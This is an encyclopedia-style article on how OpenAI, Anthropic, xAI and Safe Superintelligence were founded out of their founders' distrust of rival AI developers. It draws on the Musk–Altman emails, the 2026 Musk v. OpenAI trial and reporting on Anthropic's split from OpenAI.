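# AI labs founded out of distrust of other AI labs, and their claims to be more trustworthy

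## Which AI labs were founded out of distrust, and what they claimed

Several of the companies that build the most capable AI systems were founded by people who distrusted an existing developer of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, and who thought they could build it more safely. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence all began this way. The people who led the founding of the last three had each worked at OpenAI or helped to start it.

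The history starts in January 2014, when Google bought DeepMind, a London lab, for about $500 million. Elon Musk had invested in DeepMind and had tried to stop the sale with a rival bid, according to R&D World's *The DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI saga*, a trade-press chronology. In May 2015 Sam Altman, of the startup incubator Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that AI was probably coming whatever anyone did, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google" to develop it first. The message appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of court exhibits and emails that OpenAI published. OpenAI opened in December 2015 as a nonprofit, with Altman and Musk as co-chairs and $1 billion in pledges.

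In December 2020 Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left with a group of colleagues to start what became Anthropic. Musk quit OpenAI's board in 2018. In March 2023 he incorporated xAI and signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and its chief scientist, voted with the board to dismiss Altman in November 2023, then signed the staff letter demanding Altman's return. He left in mid-2024 to co-found Safe Superintelligence.

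| Lab | Year | Founders | Developer they distrusted | Ground of distrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2015 | Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others | Google, owner of DeepMind | One company or person controlling AGI |
| Anthropic | 2021 | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and other OpenAI staff | OpenAI | Leaders' sincerity, commercial direction, seriousness about safety |
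| xAI | 2023 | Elon Musk, with engineers from Google, DeepMind and OpenAI | OpenAI | Altman's honesty, the turn from charity to profit |
| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | Ilya Sutskever and others | OpenAI | Commercial pressure on safety work |

The last column is the least certain because the parties dispute the motives in every row. For Safe Superintelligence, it rests largely on inference. In *Pathways to AGI*, Fletcher and Khan (2026) connect Sutskever's departure to a tension inside OpenAI between fast commercialization and caution, and report that his new company aims to build a safe superintelligence before selling anything. Their account of his departure is a plausible interpretation, not a statement by Sutskever that he distrusted OpenAI. The head counts also vary. R&D World gives Anthropic seven co-founders, while AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic,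 Raise $124 Million* counts eleven people by including the other OpenAI staff who joined them.

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) notes that reducing large-scale risks from AI was an important motive in the founding of DeepMind, as it was for OpenAI and Anthropic. It adds that such companies may become more profit-driven as the financial stakes grow, so its analysis of what research each would do leaves out the companies' values.

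### Terms

A *founding story* is the account an organization gives outsiders and its own staff of why it exists. OpenAI (2015) gave one in its launch announcement, which said that human-level AI might arrive at an unpredictable time, that the world would then need a leading research institution that put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest, and that the founders hoped to build that institution. The announcement also makes a *trust claim*, a claim that powerful AI is safer in one lab's hands than in a rival's. OpenAI wrote that it could "better focus" on benefit to people because it had no financial obligations, but it didn't name who it was comparing itself with.

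In a *schism*, part of a group leaves and sets up a rival, usually claiming to uphold a purpose that the group has betrayed. Anthropic is a clear example, and the *Financial Times* used the word in its headline when the company launched. A *breakaway lab* is an AI lab whose founders left or opposed an existing lab and gave distrust of it as a reason for starting their own. xAI is an example, although Musk had left OpenAI five years before he founded it, and no faction left with him. All four labs in the table are *frontier labs*, companies that train or set out to train some of the most capable AI models of their time.

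People often leave one AI lab to start another, and that alone does not mean the new lab was founded out of distrust. Fletcher and Khan trace the founders of the French company Mistral to DeepMind and Meta, and those of Thinking Machines Lab to OpenAI, but find no comparable accusation in either case. Three people who had left OpenAI for Thinking Machines returned together in January 2026, which is hard to imagine if they had left out of distrust.

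*Organizational identity* is what members see as central, distinctive and lasting about their organization. On OpenAI's launch day, Altman told Musk that the recruits were joking about DeepMind's counteroffers because they thought DeepMind lacked "do the right thing". They already believed that moral purpose set OpenAI apart, before it had published any research. *Organizational identification* is the degree to which members define themselves by belonging to the organization. For example, an engineer who takes criticism of her employer as criticism of herself identifies with it strongly. A person can know what a lab stands for and still identify with it very little.

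### What "trust" means in these stories

Founders who say they did not trust a rival may be referring to its leader's honesty, its incentives, or its technical care over safety. They often mix these together, but it helps to separate them because each requires different evidence and a different remedy.

The complaint about honesty is directed at particular leaders. In an interview reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO talks about being labeled a doomer, his OpenAI departure*, Amodei said he left because he had lost trust in the leadership's sincerity, not because of technical disagreement. He said that working for someone who is "not an honest person" means contributing to something bad. Musk's case against OpenAI also centers on distrust of its leaders. According to R&D World's chronology, he had lost trust in Altman by late 2022. He later testified that Microsoft's investment of a reported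 $10 billion soon afterwards convinced him that Altman and Brockman were "stealing the charity".

An organization's incentives can go wrong even if everyone in it is truthful. OpenAI's nonprofit form was meant to address this. Altman's plan of June 2015 went further and would have paid researchers partly in Y Combinator equity, so that their gains would not depend on what they built. Musk objected that November, before the lab existed, that combining such stock with a nonprofit salary confused the incentives. The same worry arose inside OpenAI five years later. Waters and Kruppa (2021), in *Rebel AI group raises record cash after machine learning schism*, placed the Anthropic split after Microsoft's $1 billion investment, amid tension between research and commercial interests. Anthropic faces this problem too. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative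 to OpenAI*, reports that Amodei admits he struggles to balance safety with profit.

Technical care is the narrowest of the three senses and the easiest for an outsider to check, at least in part, because it produces papers and test results. Anthropic (2021) devoted almost all of its launch announcement to it, promising large models that people could steer and interpret, and closer use of human feedback in developing them. Jan Leike, who had led an OpenAI safety team with Sutskever, criticized the company directly on this point when he resigned in May 2024. According to Fletcher and Khan, he said that OpenAI's safety culture had fallen behind its work on products and capabilities.

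A lab can be trustworthy in one respect but not another. An honest chief executive may answer to investors who want the next model released soon, and a nonprofit may be careless. New leaders might fix dishonesty, but they do little to change incentives if the new lab has to raise money from the same kinds of investors and sell to the same kinds of customers.

Musk's complaint about DeepMind doesn't fit neatly into any of these senses. In February 2016 he wrote to Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He was worried about concentrated power, regardless of who held it or how carefully they worked. His complaint is closest to distrust of incentives, since the founders chose a structure meant to address it, a nonprofit that would spread the technology widely. But a fear of concentrated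 power applies to any lab that wins, including the one Musk co-founded.

### The evidence for motive

A lab's launch announcement is excellent evidence of what its founders wanted the public to believe on that date, but it can be poor evidence of why they founded the lab. OpenAI's announcement names neither Google nor DeepMind, although Altman's first pitch to Musk had named Google. Brockman had explained in November 2015 that he wanted to enter the field "as a neutral group". Anthropic's announcement mentions the team's earlier research but not OpenAI, where much of it took place. When OpenAI (2020) announced Amodei's departure, it quoted him thanking Altman and telling colleagues that they all shared the goal of safe AGI. Read alone, these texts would suggest that distrust played no part in the founding of either lab.

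Private messages written at the time are the best evidence of motive, because the writers did not know how things would turn out and mostly were not writing for the public. They sometimes admitted things that a press release would leave out. OpenAI's launch announcement said the lab would strongly encourage its researchers to publish. In an email three weeks later, to which Musk replied "Yup", Sutskever told Musk, Altman and Brockman that it would be fine to stop sharing the science as AI came closer, and that openness was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes".

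These messages are imperfect evidence. In May 2015, Altman was writing to Musk, a rich man who had tried to stop Google from acquiring DeepMind, and the email doesn't show whether "someone other than Google" was Altman's deepest concern or just a good opening. Much also happened by phone. Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, alleging that it had abandoned its founding mission, and both sides have published the records that suited them. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* accuses Musk of cherry-picking from Brockman's private journal, while OpenAI has published its own timeline with emails it selected.

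The lawsuit also produced sworn evidence, both in depositions (answers given under oath before a trial) and in court. The oath and hostile questioning make this evidence somewhat more reliable, but the witnesses were recalling events up to a decade old with a great deal of money at stake. Musk testified that OpenAI was motivated partly by a quarrel in about 2015, in which Google's co-founder Larry Page called him a "speciesist" for putting humans ahead of digital minds. Brockman contradicted Musk on other points, including who had pushed for a for-profit company. According to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026), the jury did not decide the merits of the case because it found that Musk had filed too late, so no court has ruled on which version of OpenAI's founding is true.

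Unlike litigants, journalists can ask many people with different interests. Kevin Roose interviewed more than 150 people for a September 2026 report in *The Atlantic* on the Anthropic split. Long Yue (龙玥) summarizes it for Chinese readers in *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*. Many of the sources are anonymous, and all are relying on memory. The most valuable piece of evidence is probably a December 2017 email in which Amodei told OpenAI's leaders that one of their fundraising ideas would damage the organization's moral legitimacy. It shows that he had a serious ethical dispute with them three years before he left, but not what finally made him leave.

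Then there are the founders' own later accounts, which are the most quoted and, on motive, among the weakest. Amodei's is a good example because he has given it so often:

- At the staff meeting in December 2020 he wished everyone well.
- Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023) reports that he left to build "a more trusted model".
- On a podcast covered in NDTV's *Anthropic Co-Founder Dario Amodei Explains Why He Left Sam Altman's OpenAI*, he spoke of a different vision and of doubts that OpenAI was serious about developing AI the right way.
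- By June 2026, when Bloomberg released an interview clip under the title *The Real Reason Anthropic's CEO Walked Away From Sam Altman*, he was asking why anyone would argue with a person whose vision they did not share and whom they did not trust.

His sister and co-founder Daniela remembers it more gently, saying that the group was "running towards something versus running away from something" (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026).

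These versions don't flatly contradict one another, and people can leave a job for several reasons at once. But the emphasis changes, and by 2026 the speaker had seen OpenAI's board crisis and was running its closest competitor. In hindsight, a person can pick out the feelings that turned out to matter from years of mixed ones. The later account may also be franker, since someone leaving in 2020 had every reason to be polite. Without something written at the time, a reader cannot tell whether the change comes from candor or hindsight.

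### Why the founding stories matter in practice

Labs' claims to be trustworthy have become arguments about who should set the rules. In the June 2026 interview, Amodei said that "trustworthy actors" should come together and put the "untrustworthy actors" in a position where they more or less have to adopt the same standards, according to Mint's *Why argue with someone you don't trust?* Altman had complained on a podcast in April that the way Anthropic talked about OpenAI did not help. A government that accepted Amodei's proposal would need a way to tell which companies are trustworthy, and a founding story is a poor test.

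Employees also hear these founding stories. OpenAI had about 770 employees when nearly all of them threatened to resign over Altman's dismissal in 2023, and Anthropic now has thousands, according to Long Yue. OpenAI's first announcement said the harm their technology could do was hard to imagine, and the founding story is one of the reasons employees hear for building it anyway. OpenAI used its story to recruit from the start. Three days before the launch announcement came out, Musk wrote, "The whole point of this release is to attract top talent." Delaney and colleagues expect a reputation for safety to help companies attract talented staff now, as well as customers.

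In 2015, OpenAI relied heavily on its mission to recruit researchers. Its first offers were for $175,000 a year, plus some Y Combinator stock. Wojciech Zaremba, one of the founding researchers, joined despite a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook's AI lab, according to Brockman's notes on pay. The day after the launch, the founders raised each salary by $100,000 and in return asked recruits to promise personally to ignore all counteroffers and trust OpenAI to take care of them.

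## OpenAI's founding against Google and DeepMind

On May 25, 2015, Altman emailed Musk to propose that someone other than Google develop AI first. The email contains most of OpenAI's founding argument. Altman asked what Musk thought of Y Combinator starting a "Manhattan Project for AI" with many of the fifty or so best people in the field. A nonprofit would hold the technology on the world's behalf, the researchers would earn startup-like money if the project worked, and the lab would support all regulation. Altman didn't explain what was wrong with Google. Musk replied two hours later that the idea was "probably worth a conversation."

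*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* also includes a fuller plan that Altman sent a month later. The lab would create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", which he thought was the safest version of the future because it spread power out. He proposed five people to govern the lab: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, and the technology billionaires Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. Although the project aimed to distribute power, those five alone would decide how to use the technology for the good of the world when the answer wasn't obvious. Altman also suggested holding back a public letter on AI regulation until the lab was under way. Musk replied, "Agree on all."

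Musk wrote about DeepMind more vividly than Altman did. In November 2015 he suggested calling the new lab "Freemind" to signal the opposite of DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach", according to *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*, Field's catalogue of trial exhibits for The Verge. In April 2016 a *New York Times* journalist asked him to respond to Mark Zuckerberg, who had called his fears about AI hysterical. Musk wrote to an aide that AI's power should be "widely distributed and not controlled by any one company or person", and added, "That is why we created OpenAI." He may have been drafting for the newspaper, but he wrote this four months after the launch and before he fell out with his co-founders, so it is better evidence of his motive than what he said in court ten years later.

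The founders worried about DeepMind's lead, Google's money, and what they took to be the wish of DeepMind's leaders for a single controlling AI. Nobody in these emails accuses DeepMind of a particular reckless act.

### Musk's account of his quarrel with Larry Page

Musk gave a more personal explanation when he testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI in April 2026. He said he had asked Google's co-founder Larry Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page had answered that this would be fine as long as artificial intelligence survived. Musk called that insane, and Page called him a "speciesist". Musk told the jury that this was the "reason OpenAI exists", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned 'charity' mission*. He had then asked himself what the opposite of Google would be and decided on "an open-source nonprofit".

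Fortune (2026) remarked that Musk had attributed the whole story of OpenAI to one insult, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) presented his testimony as "his version" of the founding. *OpenAI訴訟案 馬斯克上庭作供 揭與Google創辦人反面過程*, a report in the Hong Kong newspaper am730, places the insult at a 2015 birthday party, in front of other people. If that is right, others may have heard it too.

He is the only source for the claim that the insult led to the lab's founding. None of the 2015 emails in the published archive mentions Page, and in the earliest of them Altman proposes the project to Musk. Am730 gives no month for the party either, so the quarrel may have come after Altman's first email. The story doesn't explain why Altman proposed the project, but it may well explain why Musk agreed, and it fits what Musk wrote at the time about one company controlling AI.

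Other parts of the testimony are easier to check. Musk said that he "came up with the idea, the name, recruited the key people" and provided all of the initial funding. Altman's email contradicts his claim to the idea, unless the two men had discussed it earlier. The emails better support his claim about recruitment. On launch day he asked whether Sutskever had given a solid yes, and offered to phone anyone who was wavering. He testified that Page never spoke to him again after he recruited Sutskever from Google. According to OpenAI's own figures, reported by Fortune (2024), the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. Reports of the trial put his contribution at $38 million. He therefore didn't supply most of the money overall, though he may have at the very start.

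### How OpenAI's founders saw DeepMind

DeepMind wasn't a party to the lawsuit that made these emails public, and the emails show only its competitors' view of it. Delaney and colleagues noted that DeepMind's founders had their own concerns about safety.

The rivalry affected how OpenAI's founders interpreted DeepMind's actions. On launch day Altman told Musk that DeepMind was planning "to go to war" over recruits and had been cornering them at a conference. Companies had set up the Partnership on AI to discuss responsible AI, but in a January 2018 email Brockman said that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, had created it "to steal OpenAI's thunder". He offered no evidence, and the remark is missing from the copy of the email that OpenAI published in December 2024.

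### How the founders turned distrust into a structure

The founders feared that a single party would control AI, so they put most of their effort into deciding who would own and control OpenAI. In the articles of incorporation, filed on December 8, 2015, they declared that the corporation was "not organized for the private gain of any person", as Field reports. Altman had suggested in October that he and Musk be the first members of a safety board, which would act as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. By November he planned to require the board's consent, through the bylaws, before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity, and to refer to the rule in researchers' employment contracts.

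According to Field, Musk told Altman that October that governance was "critical", because he didn't want to fund a lab that went astray. His views on the legal form varied. In an email on November 20 he suggested an ordinary corporation with a nonprofit beside it. In another email that month he wanted an "independent, pure play 501c3", a tax-exempt charity under US law, which would keep any surplus as cash reserves. At trial he said that he could have started OpenAI as a for-profit company and "specifically chose not to". The second email supports this, but in the first he had suggested something quite close to the structure he later sued over.

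The founders also wanted independence from large companies. In September 2016 Microsoft offered OpenAI $60 million worth of computing for $10 million, on terms that included promoting Microsoft's products to other developers. Musk wrote that the offer made him feel "nauseous". Altman replied that he'd had the same reaction to the promotion terms and that Microsoft had already agreed to drop them. The founders did, however, rent computing from Google, although they had set up OpenAI as a counterweight to it. In December 2018 Altman told Musk that he was working on a deal to move OpenAI's computing from Google to Microsoft.

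Openness was the most public part of the design and the part the founders were least committed to. When a fact-checker from *Wired* asked in March 2016 whether OpenAI thought it safest to put advanced AI in as many hands as possible, Brockman wrote that if many agents had about the same capabilities, they could keep any one bad actor in check. This argument for openness is hard to reconcile with Altman's plan to build the first general AI, because whoever built it first would have no equals to keep them in check for a while.

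In January 2016 an outside critic, whose name is blacked out in the archive, wrote to Musk that open-sourcing AI would not solve the safety problem and might increase the risk to the world. Musk forwarded the message, and Sutskever conceded much of the point. He argued that in a "hard takeoff", a very rapid jump in AI's abilities, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enough hardware build unsafe AI, if that was easier to build than safe AI. He therefore told the founders that they could stop sharing the science later. He explained that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI "after its built", as the copy of the exchange at Internal Tech Emails also shows. Musk agreed, which makes it hard to accept that the "open-source nonprofit" he described in 2026 was all he thought he was founding.

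Musk sometimes doubted the project. In April 2016, when he asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, for an early unit of a new supercomputer, he wrote that the aim was safe AGI, "hopefully not paving the road to hell with good intentions". Ten years later he told *The Economist*'s editor that he had backed OpenAI to offset Google's near-total control of AI, and that the effort may have done the opposite of what he intended. According to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026), he said that both OpenAI's founding and Anthropic's later split from it sped up the AI race.

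### The dispute over control in 2017

OpenAI struggled as a nonprofit because it could not raise enough money to keep up with Google. Musk was among the first to question the nonprofit structure. In December 2016 he wrote to associates at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that DeepMind was moving very fast and that making OpenAI a nonprofit "might, in hindsight, have been the wrong move", because people felt less urgency.

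Sutskever gave Musk the technical reason in June 2017. Until recently, he said, a large cluster of computers had let a lab run more experiments but not bigger ones, and an academic group could still compete with Google. He said researchers had since learned to combine hundreds of processors on one experiment, which made the smallest competitive cluster 10 to 100 times larger. The next month, when OpenAI had 55 employees, he asked for an increase from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 and guessed that AGI would ultimately take less than $10 billion in hardware.

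That July, Brockman reported after a meeting that Musk thought the nonprofit had been right early on but "may not be the right one now". Brockman and Sutskever agreed. In August an OpenAI system beat top human players at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2, and Musk announced that it was time for the next step, calling the win "the triggering event". The four men then spent about six weeks negotiating over a for-profit company.

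Musk wanted to be chief executive and to hold between 50 and 60 percent of the shares. A draft ownership table gave him 51.2 percent and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever about 11 percent each. He proposed to appoint four directors, with one seat each for the other three, and wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". He planned for the board to grow to twelve or sixteen members, when he would have a quarter of the influence.

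The voting rule he suggested makes that second promise weaker than it sounds. All but one of the existing directors would have to approve each new member, so any two directors could refuse a newcomer. Once Musk had filled his four seats, his appointees could have blocked anyone who would have diluted his majority. He wrote that a board of sensible people almost never comes down to a pivotal vote, and he might never have used that power, but his co-founders would have had to rely on his restraint.

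Brockman and Sutskever had told Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and OpenAI, that they insisted on an ironclad agreement that no one person would have absolute control of AGI. They were willing to let Musk have near-full control for two or three years if he gave the company enough time and power was then certain to be shared more widely. When she passed this on, Musk replied, "This is very annoying. Please encourage them to go start a company." That same month, he had also told the manager of his family office to keep withholding his usual quarterly donation of $5 million.

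On September 20, 2017, Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts", which Brockman also signed. They wrote that OpenAI's goal was to make the future good and "to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's worry that Hassabis could create one, so they told Musk it was a bad idea to build "a structure where you could become a dictator if you chose to". They wrote that Musk had said he didn't want to control the final AGI, but had shown during the negotiation that absolute control was extremely important to him. Musk had also told them that their freedom to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed because the company would matter more than any individual once it was on track to AGI.

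They applied to Musk the argument he had applied to DeepMind. They objected to what the structure would permit, so they didn't need to prove that he was a bad man. By the same reasoning, one could object to Hassabis's position without showing that he was untrustworthy, and the objection would have applied to any founder of OpenAI.

In the same email, Brockman and Sutskever told Altman that they hadn't been able to fully trust his judgments because they didn't understand his "cost function", meaning what he was trying to achieve. They said his stated reasons for wanting to be chief executive had changed, and asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals. They also admitted that the prospect of financial returns in two or three years had driven their own decisions and kept them from pressing Musk on control.

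Musk replied nine minutes later that he'd had enough. They could do something on their own or continue as a nonprofit, but he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay. Otherwise he was "just being a fool" who paid for their startup. Altman wrote the next morning that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. Zilis reported that Altman had privately told her he had lost a lot of trust in Brockman and Sutskever, and wanted ten days away to think about whether to keep working with them. Less than two years after OpenAI was founded out of distrust of Google, its leaders had all expressed doubts about one another, either in writing or to Zilis.

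### Musk's departure and the Charter

The founders went back to the nonprofit but still had not solved its funding problem. Altman and the others considered selling a new cryptocurrency to the public. In January 2018, Altman warned Musk that members of the safety team had many concerns about the sale. Ten days later Musk refused to support it, saying it would destroy OpenAI's credibility.

In the same message Musk wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". Andrej Karpathy, a researcher Musk had hired away from OpenAI to work at Tesla, told him that a lab that published its work but couldn't seriously compete might be making things worse, because Google could copy every advance for free. Karpathy preferred to attach OpenAI to Tesla and use car sales to fund the research. Musk forwarded this to Sutskever and Brockman and called Tesla the only path that "could even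 hope to hold a candle to Google". The two men had already objected to an earlier plan to buy a chip company through Tesla, because Tesla's duty to its shareholders conflicted with OpenAI's mission. According to OpenAI, the team did not want to work at Tesla.

Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk* (Legum, 2026) recounts that he cited a conflict with his role at Tesla, which was developing its own AI. OpenAI says he left when he didn't get majority ownership and full control, and that he told them they would fail. Both accounts can be true. Altman testified in 2026 that he felt Musk had "abandoned us" and put the company in a very difficult place. Musk was still pessimistic in December 2018, when he put OpenAI's chance of being relevant beside DeepMind and Google, without a dramatic change, at "0%. Not 1%."

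As Musk was leaving OpenAI, Brockman wrote in an email about raising money and hiring, "Our biggest tool is the moral high ground." To keep it, he thought, they had to try their best to remain a nonprofit, put more work into safety, and make clear that they would not destroy the world "in a down-to-the-wire race". He seems to have meant this sincerely, but he also counted the moral high ground as an asset and expected the mission to become "a superpower" as AGI came near.

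The OpenAI Charter turned much of this into public commitments. Altman sent Musk the draft on April 2, 2018, a week before the planned release, and Musk thought it sounded fine. In the draft, OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable creative work. It promised to use any influence over AGI for the benefit of all and to avoid uses that "unduly concentrate power", and it said its primary duty was to humanity. It also said that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less, as Sutskever had said privately two years before. It argued that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because advocacy alone would not be enough.

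The best-known promise is the merge-and-assist clause. OpenAI was concerned that the last stage of AGI development might become a race without time for safety precautions, so it promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI first. It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

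The clause followed from the reasons for founding OpenAI in 2015 more closely than any other part of its design. A lab that exists because a dangerous developer might win should be content for a careful one to win, and the clause would have made OpenAI act on that principle. It would also have removed one drawback of founding a second lab, the extra competitor at the end of the race.

But the draft named no outside judge, so OpenAI would decide for itself whether a project was value-aligned and how likely it was to succeed. A rival with a better-than-even chance would also have a strong reason to keep its progress secret. Google was in the lead when Altman circulated the draft, and seven months earlier Brockman and Sutskever had written that they feared a dictatorship under Hassabis. Given their view of DeepMind, the clause did not oblige OpenAI to help the competitor most likely to reach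 those odds. The clause later became a point of contention in OpenAI's dealings with Microsoft.

### The for-profit arm of 2019

By March 2018 Altman was working on a different way to raise money, which would cap investors' returns. Zilis told Musk about a plan for four or five large companies to invest and get back at most 50 times their money. She updated him in April, and on March 6, 2019 Altman sent Musk a draft of the announcement.

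The draft called the new company, OpenAI LP, a "capped-profit" company. First-round investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would belong to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board would control the company. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors and employees had to agree in writing that the Charter came first, even at the expense of their returns. The draft repeated OpenAI's readiness to merge with a value-aligned organization. OpenAI said it made the change because it expected to need many billions of dollars and had been unable to raise that much as a nonprofit.

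The founders kept the nonprofit in control but gave up its freedom from financial obligations, the basis of their 2015 claim to trustworthiness. The cap on investors' returns, at 100 times their investment, limits profits only if the company succeeds on an enormous scale. The board had enough authority to dismiss Altman in 2023, but it couldn't make the dismissal last.

In the emails, Musk did not object to the structure. After Bloomberg described OpenAI as a group he had co-founded, he asked only that Altman make clear that Musk had no financial interest in the for-profit arm. When Musk learned in October 2022 that OpenAI was valued at $20 billion, he complained that it was "a bait and switch". Altman replied, "I agree this feels bad," and offered him shares. Musk testified that the offer "felt like a bribe".

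### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk sued in 2024. He claimed that Altman, Brockman and OpenAI had breached a charitable trust (a legal duty to use his donations for the charity's purpose) and had unjustly enriched themselves. He accused Microsoft of aiding and abetting them. He wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman, undo the company's restructuring, and send money to OpenAI's nonprofit. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) puts the amount at more than $130 billion, while other reports put it at $150 billion.

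OpenAI's lawyers answered that Musk's donations had come with no commitment that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit, that he had himself pushed for a for-profit entity to compete with Google, and that he sued only after founding a competitor. The trial opened in Oakland, California, in April 2026 and lasted three weeks. Brockman disclosed at the trial that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion. Two law professors, from New York University and Harvard, told the jury they saw no problem with the for-profit entity, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, said it was "ironic" for Musk to warn that AI could cause extinction while building an AI company.

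The exhibits support each side on different points. Musk had a genuine interest in a nonprofit with a broad mission, and Brockman and Sutskever admitted in writing in 2017 that money had influenced them. The closest thing in the emails to the promise Musk alleged is a report from Zilis in the days after that quarrel. She wrote that Altman was "great with keeping non-profit", and that Brockman and Sutskever knew they would have to guarantee they wouldn't go off and do something else. These are secondhand notes of conversations, and the guarantee was more about whether the two would stay at OpenAI than about whether it would always be a nonprofit.

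The exhibits make it very hard to argue that Musk opposed a for-profit company in principle. In September 2017 he had an adviser register one as OpenAI's proposed new structure. Quartz (2026) reported that he testified he would have accepted a small for-profit arm "as long as the tail didn't wag the dog". That makes his complaint about size and control. A donor can reasonably make that complaint, but a promise about size and control is harder to date or to prove broken.

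Altman and Musk largely agree on why they started OpenAI. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports Altman's testimony that they did so in part because they believed no single person should control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are". Musk had written much the same in 2016, but each now thinks the other is the person who must be kept from controlling it.

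On May 18, 2026, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it the same day and dismissed the claims. The law allowed three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. Musk said he had understood the full extent of OpenAI's change only in 2023, but the jury found that he had known of the conduct as early as 2021.

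The jurors decided only when the claims in Musk's suit had expired, so it remains undecided whether the founders made an enforceable promise in 2015 and whether anyone broke it. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt was therefore wrong to say the finding confirmed that the suit was "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". Nor did the jurors accept Musk's view that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity and that "the only question is WHEN they did it!"

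Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that his lawyer reserved the right to appeal. The judge suggested an appeal would be difficult, because when a claim expired is a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer. In July 2026, *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (International Business Times, 2026) still described this appeal as something Musk had vowed to file. The appeal it reported as already before the Ninth Circuit was xAI's, in a separate case that accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets about data centers.

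## Anthropic's break with OpenAI

Near the end of an all-staff video meeting in December 2020, Dario Amodei told OpenAI's employees that he and six colleagues were resigning to start an organization devoted to AI safety. Employees wondered who would train GPT-4 and who their new manager would be. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director and one of the six, wrote in the chat that he loved them all. According to Long Yue, OpenAI then removed the seven from the call, closed their email and Slack accounts, and locked their laptops remotely.

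Anthropic has usually said that its founders left OpenAI over safety. Amodei's notes from his time there suggest that distrust was a reason. He believed that Altman was deceiving him and came to think that neither Altman nor Brockman should control AGI. Former colleagues also cite years of rivalry over power and credit.

Reporters disagree about how much each explanation matters. *《今こそ知りたい！》上場間近のAI企業･アンソロピック､設立のきっかけとなった｢オープンAIの内紛｣とは？* (Karen Hao, 2026) traces Amodei's resignation to a deep conflict with Altman over the safety of superintelligent AI. In a March 2026 report republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima, Keach Hagey of *The Wall Street Journal* accepts that safety mattered but also cites "personal wounds that have never healed".

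### How many people left

The seven people who announced their departure from OpenAI together also count as Anthropic's founders. Financial Express' *How seven OpenAI defectors built Anthropic into a trillion-dollar AI contender* (2026) lists them as Dario and Daniela Amodei, Jared Kaplan, Chris Olah, Sam McCandlish, Tom Brown and Jack Clark.

OpenAI gave the group a few weeks to recruit from its staff, so more people joined after the meeting and sources differ on the total. Hagey writes that the Amodeis left with "nearly a dozen other employees", which is close to the eleven people that AI Business counted in 2021. Exame's *Os dissidentes do ChatGPT* gives nine, which matches neither the number of founders nor the size of the larger group.

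The employment details are also untidy. Mint's *Meet the five Anthropic co-founders* describes Kaplan as a research consultant to OpenAI who had also been a professor at Johns Hopkins University since 2012. It dates Brown's exit to 2021, possibly because he stayed on the payroll for some weeks after the announcement. According to The New Indian Express' *Five things to know about Anthropic*, the group launched Anthropic four weeks after leaving.

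### What the reporters had to work with

Most of the detail comes from three investigations published in 2026, when both companies were preparing to go public and people on each side had a great deal to gain from a flattering account. Hagey interviewed current and former employees of both companies and people close to their leaders, and she quotes an email Altman sent to OpenAI's board. Her article includes no reply from Altman, Brockman or OpenAI.

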